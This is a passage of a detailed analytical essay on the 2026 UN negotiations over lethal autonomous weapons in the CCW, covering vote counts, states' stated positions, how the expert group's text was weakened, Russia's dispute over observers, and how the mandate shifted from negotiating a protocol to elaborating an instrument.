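### What the numbers would be worth in a vote

A majority of the CCW's 128 parties is 65, and two thirds is 86. Comparing the counts with these thresholds requires excluding states that are not parties.

| Count | CCW parties in it | Share of the 128 | Reaches a majority? | Reaches two thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 96 to 122 | 75% to 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 130 | At least 63 | At least 49% | Almost certainly | Uncertain |
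| 98 | At most 98 | At most 77% | Yes, unless 34 or more are not parties | Yes, unless 13 or more are not parties |
| 76 | 70 | 55% | Yes | No |
| 47 | At most 47 | At most 37% | No | No |

Between 96 and 122 of the CCW's 128 parties voted for L.37. Of those parties, 126 are UN members, and the other two, the Holy See and Palestine, have no vote in the Assembly. Another 67 UN members are outside the CCW. Even if all 67 voted for L.37, the remaining 96 yes votes must have come from parties. The upper limit is 122 because four of the five opponents, all except North Korea, are parties. So at least three quarters of the CCW's parties voted for negotiations in the CCW.

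If all 98 states were parties to the convention, they would make up 77% of its parties. Six of the 76 states are not parties. If the same share of the 98 were non-parties, about 90 would be parties, or 70% of the total, which is still above two thirds.

Only the count of 76 states has a published number of parties to the convention. That number is 70, five more than a majority. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had put it at 66, one more than a majority. The 70 parties are 16 short of two thirds of all parties, but they could still win a two-thirds vote under the Vienna Convention's default rule, which ignores abstentions, if all 70 voted yes and no more than 35 parties voted no.

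If CCW parties voted on the question in L.37, supporters would win easily, since only four parties voted against that resolution. A vote on a binding protocol would be closer, and neither the Assembly nor the CCW has held one. Under the CCW's consensus rule, however, a majority of any size is not enough.

### Why the Assembly's vote does not bind the CCW

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make recommendations, but its resolutions do not bind states except on internal matters such as the UN budget. Computer Weekly notes that only Security Council resolutions are binding. The CCW is a separate treaty whose parties make decisions under their own procedures, so L.37 could only call on them to negotiate. The Assembly could have opened its own negotiations by majority vote, but the resolution left them to the CCW.

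About a third of the states that can vote in the Assembly have not joined the CCW, so a large majority there partly reflects the votes of governments that have no say in the CCW's ordinary decisions.

A yes vote in New York also does not commit a government to insist on the same thing in Geneva. In November, none of the parties that had voted for L.37 blocked the mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, although the mandate fell short of what they had called for three weeks earlier.

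### What the counts leave out

Every count gives each state equal weight. The United States, which accounts for roughly a third of the world's military spending, and Russia, which is fighting a large war with drones, each count as one of the five no votes, the same as Belarus. Some supporters also have significant armed forces. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reported that France and Germany signed the joint statement in 2025, although Britain did not.

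The counts also give little indication of how much a government cares. Some supporters have pressed for far more than L.37 contains. In the First Committee in October 2026, Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", and Egypt wanted a fixed timeframe for finishing the talks. Others have done little beyond voting yes or letting a group speak for them.

Automated Decision Research offers some evidence on this by recording which countries speak. At the March 2026 session, 49 countries spoke for themselves or for a group, and 26 of them spoke at least five times. Of those 26, 13 support a binding instrument, 8 do not and 5 have not declared a position. Supporters therefore make up 50% of the most active states, compared with about 67% when the 130 supporting states are divided by the UN's 193 members. Russia and the United States were among the five most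 frequent speakers in March and among the top three at the final session. How often a state speaks is an imperfect measure of its commitment, since it also depends on staff and money, but the most frequent speakers do most of the bargaining over a text.

The largest gap in the five counts is that none measures whether a state would join a treaty without the United States and Russia. The 47-country statement even suggests a preference for including them, as it refers to negotiations "within the CCW" and says the signatories are "determined to work with all delegations towards a consensus outcome". A government could appear in every row of the table and still refuse to sign a free-standing treaty. This seems especially likely for American allies, whose forces train and operate with American ones. The 130 is therefore better read as an upper estimate of such a treaty's early membership than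 as a forecast.

### The 2026 opinion poll

Supporters of a treaty also cite public opinion. According to Løvold, 94% of British respondents to a survey published in October 2026 supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons, and support was similarly strong in France and Germany. The polling company Dynata, which recruits respondents mainly through online panels, conducted the survey with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI.

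The institute is a party to the debate. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum in New York that the institute sponsored that September with six governments, the ICRC and others. Ministers and UN officials there urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument in November. The poll may still be accurate, but Løvold's account gives neither the sample size nor the full question, and both matter for a result as lopsided as 94%. Few people would probably tell a pollster that they oppose controls on AI weapons, particularly if the question does not mention drawbacks, such as the possibility that an adversary ignores the treaty.

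An earlier Ipsos survey in 28 countries, commissioned by Stop Killer Robots, asked about the weapons themselves and found a smaller majority, 61%, opposed to their use in war. The two figures can't be read as a trend, because someone can accept autonomous weapons and still want a treaty to control them. Both suggest that a treaty would be popular, at least before people hear arguments against it. But the 2026 results are from Britain, France and Germany, and none of those governments voted against L.37.

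## Why some states oppose binding rules

Few governments openly oppose a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, counts about a dozen (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The coalition also counts 130 supporters, which leaves roughly 50 UN members that have taken neither side. Only five states voted against resolution L.37, probably because it called for less than a treaty.

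Many of these governments explained what they wanted at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, days after the expert group adopted its set of elements. Speech-recognition software produced the United Nations transcript of the meeting, partly from interpreters' English, so the transcript is more reliable for the governments' positions than for their exact words.

### The opponents

Russia opposed binding rules most directly. Its delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Russia agreed that humans must control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It said the expert group could continue as "a forum for discussions". In November, according to Løvold, Russia objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" even in a draft that no longer promised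 a binding outcome. At the September meeting it also opposed work on explosive weapons in populated areas, again because it considered existing law sufficient. Russia may therefore be objecting less to rules on autonomy in particular than to new humanitarian law of any kind.

In September the United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. The group would spend this time "further elaborating and clarifying" how existing rules apply. The United States did not reject an instrument, and a government could want all of this and still favour a treaty. Norway, which favours one, also proposed meetings of specialists, but alongside negotiations, as in the talks that led to Protocol V.

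The American reasons are clearer from the expert group's session in March 2026. Two outside researchers describe it in *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, in wordings such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already demand human judgement, and that no single standard could suit every weapon. For example, a system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying what level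 is appropriate.

The wording "context-appropriate" would also have let the standard vary with the situation, which weakens the argument about a single standard. The United States seems to have objected mainly to the word "control", which it fears would shift attention from the commander's responsibility to the technical link between operator and machine. In September the expert group settled on "control and human judgment", which avoids the phrase "human control", and the United States praised the result.

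The United States began voting against the General Assembly's resolutions only in 2025, but it had preferred voluntary measures long before then. The *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) proposed that the CCW work towards a set of best practices for reviewing new weapons. Nine years later, the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating", and the United States promoted a non-binding declaration on military AI.

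Israel's opposition to binding rules is clear from its vote against L.37 and from a Reuters report on the November conference. The report, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, names Israel, Russia and the United States as arms producers that opposed such rules. In its short September statement, Israel gave no reasons for its position. It stressed that the set of elements did not prejudge what kind of document might follow, and said it was ready to continue "constructive discussion".

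India wanted the expert group to have enough time to "continue deliberations" and to be a place where governments compare national practice, which is close to the American request. Its own concerns were that rules could hold back legitimate research or stigmatise a technology with peaceful uses, and it reminded the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". But India called the elements a strong foundation and did not rule out an instrument, so it is better described as opposed to negotiating now than to any treaty.

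### The states in the middle

Britain, France and Germany left the legal form open. France went furthest in September, when it said the next mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, though it would work towards any mandate that all could accept. Germany, which like France had signed the 2025 joint statement in favour of negotiations, spoke of "advancing and deepening" work on a meaningful instrument. Britain asked for a mandate that built on the group's results and could "command broad support", and did not mention negotiations. France and Germany also wrote a paper with Belgium and Singapore on possible next steps. According to Brazil, one option was to continue the existing talks, so the paper did not commit its sponsors to a treaty.

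Singapore called a legally binding instrument the "gold standard" but hesitated because it thought a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. South Korea also wanted all major states in the process, and Japan wanted rules that could command consensus. These governments might well accept a treaty that Washington accepted, so American opposition probably keeps other states from supporting one.

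China is harder to place because it supports a ban on weapons that it defines very narrowly. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it listed five characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

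In 2022 China used the same list of five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It classed systems as acceptable if they stay under human control and a human can stop them. If a ban covered only weapons with all five characteristics, a weapon with a working off switch would be exempt. Weapons that attack regardless of target are already illegal, and few commanders would want one they could not stop, so China could support such a ban without giving up much. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would apply even to those with an off switch.

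In September 2026 China said it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped that "consensus-based negotiations" would produce a mutually acceptable mandate. It did not say whether any resulting rules should be binding. Reuters did not name China among the opponents in November, but it gave only examples.

### Whether existing law is enough

States disagree about whether existing law is clear enough. In September, after more than a decade of talks in the CCW, the United States itself said the group "simply needs more time" on how existing rules apply to these weapons, which is good evidence that the law is not clear enough. Austria warned that without legal clarity there could be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

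Opponents of binding rules argue that each government can check its own weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. Human Rights Watch notes in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that this is an obligation for "many states". It does not bind the United States, Israel or India, which have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

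A review can catch a plainly unlawful weapon, but it cannot produce a common standard, because each government judges its own weapons and rarely publishes the result. A software update could also change what a weapon attacks after it has passed its review, and the expert group could not agree on when a modified system needs another one. France, Ireland and the United States all said this question was unresolved.

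The pressure of war can also weaken the American standard of "appropriate" judgement. The Lieber Institute's essay cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, a system that generated tens of thousands of names and had a reported error rate of 10%. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts, and Lavender only recommended targets, so it was not an autonomous weapon. If the reports are accurate, they show that human judgement can quickly become a formality. Supporters of a treaty face the same problem, because a clause that required only human approval would not have prevented this.

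The reply to the first objection shows that the law needs clarifying, but voluntary guidelines could also clarify it, which is roughly what the United States offers. Some of what treaty supporters want would also be new law. Attacking enemy soldiers is generally lawful, and no existing rule specifically forbids using a sensor to select them. A ban on weapons that target people therefore needs its own justification, such as the difficulty of recognising a surrender or the moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill.

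### Whether the weapons can be defined

In September 2026, the expert group adopted a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems by consensus. This greatly weakened an objection that governments could make for years, that nobody knew what a treaty would cover. Russia, Israel and India did not block the characterisation. The United States called it "flexible and clear" and said agreement had taken so long because the technology was changing and the group did not want to cover too much or too little.

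A characterisation falls short of a legal definition, though. Italy welcomed it as broad enough to refine later, and the group's chair issued a separate declaration on how to interpret it, which suggests that delegations read it differently. They would have to settle those differences in a treaty, because the definition would determine which weapons are illegal. Negotiations routinely settle such differences, so the lack of an agreed definition is a weak reason not to start one.

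In the more serious version of the objection, India worries that rules written now will not keep pace with the technology or will obstruct its peaceful uses. Supporters of binding rules reply that the early ban on blinding lasers worked, and the ICRC adds that autonomous weapons will be much harder to contain once armies have deployed them. The laser ban, Protocol IV, prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people but still allows rangefinders and other military lasers. A rule on autonomous weapons could similarly restrict how armies select and attack targets without restricting research on computer vision, which answers India's worry about peaceful uses. The laser ban is weaker evidence that early rules on autonomous weapons would work, because blinding lasers had a narrow purpose and armies could give them up easily.

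### Verification and cheating

None of the four opponents raised the difficulty of verifying compliance in September, but it is a common objection in the wider debate and hard to answer. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look the same as one that does not. The difference may be a software setting, which the owner could change even after a full inspection of the code, and few armies would allow such an inspection.

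Supporters of binding rules can point out that humanitarian treaties often do without inspections, as Protocol IV does. States, journalists and the ICRC look for evidence of violations after the fact, and governments that care about their reputation have some reason to comply. This is a fair reply for rules on use, such as a ban on launching autonomous weapons in a town, but it is much less convincing for a ban on possessing a capability. Even for rules on use, investigators would need to know whether a human or the weapon had selected the target. The weapon's records could help, but Brazil and Ireland complained that the expert group had removed the traceability requirement from its final text.

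Some states oppose binding rules partly because they fear rivals would cheat. In 2023 the United States argued that a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that complied with it, and Breaking Defense reported that the United States also worried about losing life-saving uses of the technology. According to the Lieber Institute's essay, American delegates still argue that fixed standards would put their forces at a disadvantage against adversaries without such limits.

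Slower detection makes cheating more attractive whenever cheating brings a short-term gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two rivals each gain 3 points from a year in which both keep to the rules and 1 point from a year in which neither does. A rival that secretly cheats gains 5 points a year until the other finds out and abandons the rules for good. Let *d* be the weight a government gives next year's gains relative to this year's, and *n* the number of years before discovery. Complying is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*dⁿ*, or *dⁿ* ≥ 0.5. If discovery takes one year, *d* has to be at least 0.5. If it takes four years, *d* has to be at least 0.84, so only a fairly patient government would comply.

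One reply is that the same argument would count against the existing laws of war. Armies that obey those laws already fight opponents that break them, and the United States does not conclude that the laws should be voluntary. This answers the general claim that a rule is pointless if some states will violate it, but a particular rule could still put the states that obey it at a disadvantage. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so a force that had to keep a human able to switch off every weapon might lose the use of its drones while its enemy could still use similar ones. The disadvantage would be smaller under rules that left anti-missile guns and similar defences alone, as the ICRC's proposal might in places without civilians. The objection still applies to offensive drones in a war like the one in Ukraine.

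### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

Russia and the United States also argue that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. Russia told the September meeting that these weapons could significantly reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to limit. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, cites one of the 11 guiding principles to support the view that the technology can help armies uphold the law. A machine does not panic or tire, and because it has no life to protect, it can wait for better information before firing. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*, summarising the case for autonomy, notes that a machine may also react faster than a person and keep soldiers out of danger.

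Critics doubt that a machine can interpret a complicated battlefield. It might mistake an innocent movement for a threat, for example. Which side is right probably depends on the setting, since the open sea is much simpler than a crowded street. Armies have published too little data comparing machines with human soldiers to settle the question.

The possibility that autonomous weapons could spare civilians is a good argument against banning all of them, but most supporters of binding rules do not propose that. The argument also gives governments a reason to accept rules on quality, because an autonomous weapon can spare civilians only if it works as expected. Yet the expert group's final text left out earlier references to reliability and predictability. Austria blamed late changes to the text on a few delegations that it did not name. The Pentagon's directive already requires rigorous testing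 in realistic conditions, so a treaty requirement to test weapons properly would add little to existing US policy.

### Stated reasons and inferred motives

Opponents have stated some of their strategic reasons publicly. The American argument about adversaries is openly about military advantage, and India's mention of different security realities is a diplomatic reference to the dangers in its region. A state can have these reasons and still sincerely believe that existing law is adequate.

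Other motives attributed to these states are inferences. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News said, in a passage on advocacy groups' complaints, that Russia and the United States want "a freer hand" to develop such weapons. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the advocacy group Lex International, concluded that both had wanted a process that let them veto binding rules. Neither government has described its aims this way. The inferences are plausible because both countries are developing these weapons, but they come from people who want a treaty.

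The Lieber Institute's essay describes a dispute in which the Pentagon resisted contract terms from the AI company Anthropic that would have restricted fully autonomous weapons, and insisted on access for "any lawful use". The United States has therefore resisted extra limits at home as well as in Geneva, which suggests that it wants to keep its options open and is not objecting only to the drafting of a treaty. But a government that sincerely thinks existing law is enough would probably do the same.

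If a government changed its position once others had met its objection, it would be easier to tell whether it had objected out of principle or interest. The September agreement on a characterisation of autonomous weapons was a partial test, because the lack of one had been one of the standard reasons for waiting. Days later, Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position on regulation "remains unchanged".

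## How objections delayed the meetings and weakened the expert group's text

The need for consensus had already set back treaty supporters before the Review Conference discussed a mandate. In September 2026 the expert group cut several safeguards from its draft so that every government would accept it. In November Russia held up three meetings in a row over when observers could speak, and two of them ended without an agreed agenda.

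### The draft before the last session

On 7 July 2026, the expert group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft final report that contained the set of elements. The elements had been losing content for some time. In March, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to Varella's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026).

One of the earlier losses was a limit on targets. In its December version, the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) limited autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The July draft had no such limit. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops, but a weapon programmed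 to attack buses of that kind could hit it afterwards.

The ICRC wanted this limit back, along with a ban on weapons that target people. It still considered the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument, provided the parties kept its main provisions.

### What the group removed

The last session opened on Monday 31 August. In den Bosch issued a revised draft on Thursday morning, and the group adopted the final version on Friday night. The table compares earlier wording with the final version. The phrase on ethics comes from the December 2025 text, and the other quotations come from the ICRC's summary of the July draft and delegates' descriptions of the final version.

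| Subject | Earlier wording | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A ban on making weapons that could not be used lawfully | No ban |
| Functioning | "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" | Use and anticipated effects that "can be understood" |
| Human role | "human judgement and control", with human review of targets | "control and human judgment", without the review |
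| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |

In den Bosch himself removed the production ban, then numbered paragraph 34, in Thursday's draft. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, some delegations rejected the verb "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. No verb was acceptable to everyone, and In den Bosch suggested that future negotiations could return to the paragraph.

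Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines were among the delegations that regretted the decision. Cuba said most of the room had supported the paragraph, and New Zealand thought less prescriptive wording could have saved it. Without a production ban, a state could build and stockpile a weapon that it could never lawfully use. There is a precedent in the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids states to use or transfer the weapons but not to make them.

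The requirements on functioning were still in Thursday's draft, although Chile complained that "explainable" no longer had the same weight as the other three terms. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as part of humanitarian law, and added an explanation of what they meant in this context. A compromise seemed possible. Earlier in the week one delegation had proposed requiring only that a weapon be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable and explainable to inform human judgement, and restoring the word "realistic" to a passage on simulations.

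By Friday night the group had replaced all this with a much looser requirement, that a weapon's effects "can be understood". This is harder to test than reliability, which a manufacturer can measure by counting how often the weapon attacks the wrong object in trials. The phrase also leaves open who has to understand the effects and how well. The July draft also prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires, and that paragraph is not among the reported deletions. The prohibition implies some predictability, because a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. But it applies when someone uses the weapon, whereas the deleted clause would also have guided the engineers who design it.

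The press paid most attention to the deletion of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The requirement is puzzling if read literally, because a weapon that waits for a person to approve each target is not autonomous in the usual sense. It may have meant that a person should check the list or type of targets before launch. Either way, removing it left each government freer to decide what human judgement involves.

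### Who asked for the changes

The Washington Post reconstructed the last day in an article of 26 September, using documents and accounts from three people familiar with the talks. The United States and Russia forced the removals, according to a summary of the article by the Indian news agency IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a longer summary for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, describes a closed session with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly double the diplomatic staff of other delegations. The changes came so fast that smaller delegations struggled to keep up, and under the consensus rule anything they did not object to in time would pass.

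Reuters also reported on the last day that opposition from the United States and Russia had put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Human Rights Watch named both governments after the session. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots accused them and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots campaign for a treaty, but the Reuters report also supports the Post's account.

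In public, both governments had sounded much more accommodating. On Thursday Russia called the revised draft "another step in the right direction". The United States said that the draft balanced the important elements and that the main work left was "a technical exercise" to make sure the text stated the law correctly. In den Bosch, also a lawyer, replied with the French phrase "pas trop de zèle", a warning against overdoing it.

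The American request was reasonable in itself, because a text should describe a rule as existing law only if it is. The group could have met the request without deleting the clauses on predictability and reliability, by labelling them as good practice. The United States had also asked for clear labelling of anything that was not a legal principle.

A pending change in domestic policy may help explain why the American delegation resisted language so close to its own country's rules. According to the Xinhua summary, President Trump signed a memorandum in June ordering an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The existing directive, from 2023, has provisions similar to some of those deleted in Geneva, and the new one had not appeared by late September. The United States may have been reluctant to endorse internationally what it was about to rewrite, though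 this is only an inference.

The United States also lobbied outside the meetings. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that it had formally approached at least six countries about the draft, and one of the diplomats took this as a sign that it wanted consensus. This is compatible with the Post's account, since the United States could have wanted a text that was both agreed and weak.

Other governments also had objections. According to the United Nations transcript, on Thursday afternoon India wanted more work on the measures to reduce risk, Pakistan wanted more work on paragraph 35, and China said that some of its concerns had not been addressed. Some of these governments may have been glad to let the United States and Russia cut the text. Those two appear to have led the changes, but the other governments may not all have opposed them.

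### Why supporters accepted the weaker text

On Thursday, several supporters of stronger rules said the draft should not be weakened further. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward, Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable", and Norway described the draft as a "razor-thin landing zone". The group then weakened the draft again, and none of these supporters blocked the weaker text.

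Governments that wanted a stronger text had little to gain from a veto. If the group had adopted nothing, opponents could have told the Review Conference that 30 days of formal meetings over three years had produced no common ground. The government that vetoed the text for being too weak would also have been blamed for the collapse. When other delegations know this, they have much less reason to heed a warning that the text must not get any weaker.

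The session nearly ran out of time. On Friday evening, In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice of continuing a meeting as though its last day had not ended, and scheduled the delegates to resume in another room at 7.30 p.m. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement on Saturday.

In a statement on the last day, Human Rights Watch said that improvements, such as a ban on targeting people, "can wait for negotiations", but urged the parties to keep the provisions on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The group removed those provisions too, but the organisation still called the resulting text a "sufficient foundation". Austria complained about the late deletions but also wanted the text to serve as the basis for a negotiating mandate.

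The argument has some merit. The elements were a basis for an instrument, so negotiators could still add a missing clause later. France and Portugal had both reminded the group that it was not writing a treaty. The final version also kept a description of the weapons, some prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on accountability, which is more than governments have had at the start of some other negotiations.

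But if the negotiations took place in the CCW, supporters would need the consent of the governments that had just removed the clauses to restore them. That would probably be harder than defending clauses already in the draft. The promise to fix the text later was much more convincing for a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

Supporters did better on the description of the weapons. In den Bosch recorded on Friday that the description depended on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose or main function. A drone that could select and attack targets by itself would therefore be covered even if it was built mainly for reconnaissance and its owner called it a surveillance aircraft.

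The description excludes some attacks on a "specific group of targets", and In den Bosch also explained this exclusion. It can apply if officers have themselves identified a particular tank formation and send a weapon against it. It does not apply if they send the weapon to find anything that matches the category "tank", because the weapon then determines which tanks to attack. This distinction could matter a great deal in a treaty, but a government could later dispute it because In den Bosch read it into the record and did not put it in the paragraph itself.

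At the same meeting, Turkey said that "must" in the text referred only to obligations that each state already had, and that the references to control and human judgement created no new standard. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

The recommendations were also cautious. The group asked the Review Conference to "consider and endorse" the elements, but "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and to decide by consensus on the group's possible future work. Turkey said qualifiers like these were essential to its agreement. It endorsed the report on the understanding that it was not a basis for negotiating a protocol, although Austria had endorsed it as one.

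### Russia's dispute over observers

Observers can attend CCW meetings but take no part in decisions. They include the ICRC, UN agencies, campaign groups and the European Union, which has attended since the first Review Conference in 1995. All 27 EU members are parties to the convention, but the EU also speaks as a bloc and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

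At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia accused observers of making "politicized statements" against parties and of undermining the convention's work, according to the United Nations transcript. It argued that Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure gives observers no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions. It also said they should keep to their field of expertise and not accuse states.

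Long practice supported the EU's position, but Russia read the rules in a way that gave it little weight. This is awkward for Russia because its own leverage came from the consensus rule, which also rests on practice.

Russia let the September meeting go ahead by agreeing to confirm the rules, on condition that observers spoke only on their specialities and made no accusations. It said the confirmation would otherwise be "null and void". It added that its agreement set no precedent, so the parties would have to settle the matter again in November.

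On 12 and 13 November the parties to the protocols on explosive remnants of war and on mines held their annual meetings. Russia would accept the agenda, the rules and the organisation of work only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", as Løvold reported. It also wanted an assurance that the slot would end if any party complained of a breach.

Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The description seems fair, because one party could have silenced every observer, including the ICRC and others uninvolved in the quarrel, by objecting to a single sentence from the EU. Germany and other EU members said the condition would "upend the powers" of the president, who normally runs the debate. Britain objected to the end-of-day slot because it "implies that they have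 nothing to add".

The United States and Panama also criticised the conditions. The United States opposed Russia on the observers in the same month that it joined Russia in resisting a binding mandate on autonomous weapons. Either government could make a treaty harder to reach by withholding its consent, without coordinating with the other.

EU members could have ended the deadlock by accepting Russia's terms, and Russia complained that they had responded badly to an earlier compromise proposal. If they had accepted, each member could still have criticised Russia in its own name, but the EU would have lost its normal place in the debate, and Russia would have gained a precedent for using the agenda to control who speaks.

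Russia probably did not start the dispute over observers to stop a treaty on autonomous weapons. It said the parties had been discussing the issue since 2023, and it also raised the issue at meetings about mines and unexploded shells. Even so, the timing suited Russia, which did not want negotiations, because the dispute left the Review Conference less time for open debate on a mandate.

### Meeting without an agenda

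The parties use the two protocol meetings to review what countries are doing about mines, booby-traps and unexploded munitions. Without an agenda, they could not hold that review that year. The dispute also kept out people who work on the problem. The United Nations report of the mines protocol meeting in November 2025 lists the UN Mine Action Service and an international demining centre in Geneva among the observers.

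Weekend talks produced no solution, and the Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November without an agreed agenda or rules of procedure. Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported.

Without an agenda, delegates can still consult informally, but they cannot easily take formal decisions. The parties worked around this problem in 2024 by meeting informally. In 2025 they cut their annual meeting from three days to one, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. They still scheduled the expert group's sessions for 2026.

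The bargaining over autonomous weapons depended less on the plenary than other business did, because Schialer's closed consultations on the mandate could continue while the agenda was in dispute. The public and most observers could not follow these consultations. Russia's objection to observers speaking in open meetings thus favoured meetings that observers did not attend.

The review of the existing convention and its protocols was easier to give up. The expert group's mandate was ending, so the parties had to decide whether its work would continue. Reviewing how well states were carrying out the rules on mines or incendiary weapons had no such deadline, and those rules would stay in force without a review.

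Review Conferences normally record their assessment of the convention in a final declaration, but accounts differ on whether this one adopted any. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that it did, and that it also approved estimated costs for 2027. However, the article appeared on the afternoon of 20 November, and the conference ended on the 21st. UN officials often draft a conference's report in the past tense before delegates adopt it, so the article may describe a draft rather than the outcome. Unless the conference's official final document confirms that a declaration was adopted, the claim remains unproven.

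## How the mandate changed from negotiating a protocol to elaborating an instrument

Delegations bargained over the mandate all week, mostly in Schialer's closed consultations. They started from two proposals to negotiate a protocol. By early Saturday, 21 November, they had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and "protocol" with "instrument".

### The two proposals

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties negotiate a sixth protocol within a year. An expert group would meet for 25 days in three sessions in 2027 and send a draft protocol to the parties' annual meeting later that year, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The proposal listed no prohibitions, leaving negotiators to work them out from the expert group's conclusions, in particular the set of elements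 from September.

Schialer's draft mandate of 23 October also aimed at a protocol but allowed two years. It scheduled 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol due by 2028. That was five more days of talks than the seven countries wanted, with a later deadline. Early in the conference a clear majority backed the draft mandate, according to Løvold, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

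The two proposals were closer to each other than to what the opponents wanted. The United States proposed discussing optional guidelines for five years, as Imogen Foulkes reported in *Killer robots* (2026), an article for the American broadcaster NPR. Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, said it was "premature" to develop restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes, citing the Associated Press. The parties could settle on a period between one and five years, but it was much harder to find a middle position on whether the result would be binding. Most of the drafts from the last two days were attempts to find one.

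### The drafts of 19 to 21 November

The most detailed account of these drafts is by Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The table uses the times and wording from that account, and its last column compares each draft with the previous one.

| Reported time | Wording | What supporters gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "negotiate" a "protocol" by 2028 | Nothing, except the one-year deadline |
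| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Nothing yet, but both key words were now in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | The emphasis on new rules |
| Friday night | A "protocol" | Nothing |
| Friday night, later | An instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A fully binding text |
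| Friday night, later still | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any commitment that part of the text would bind |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions |

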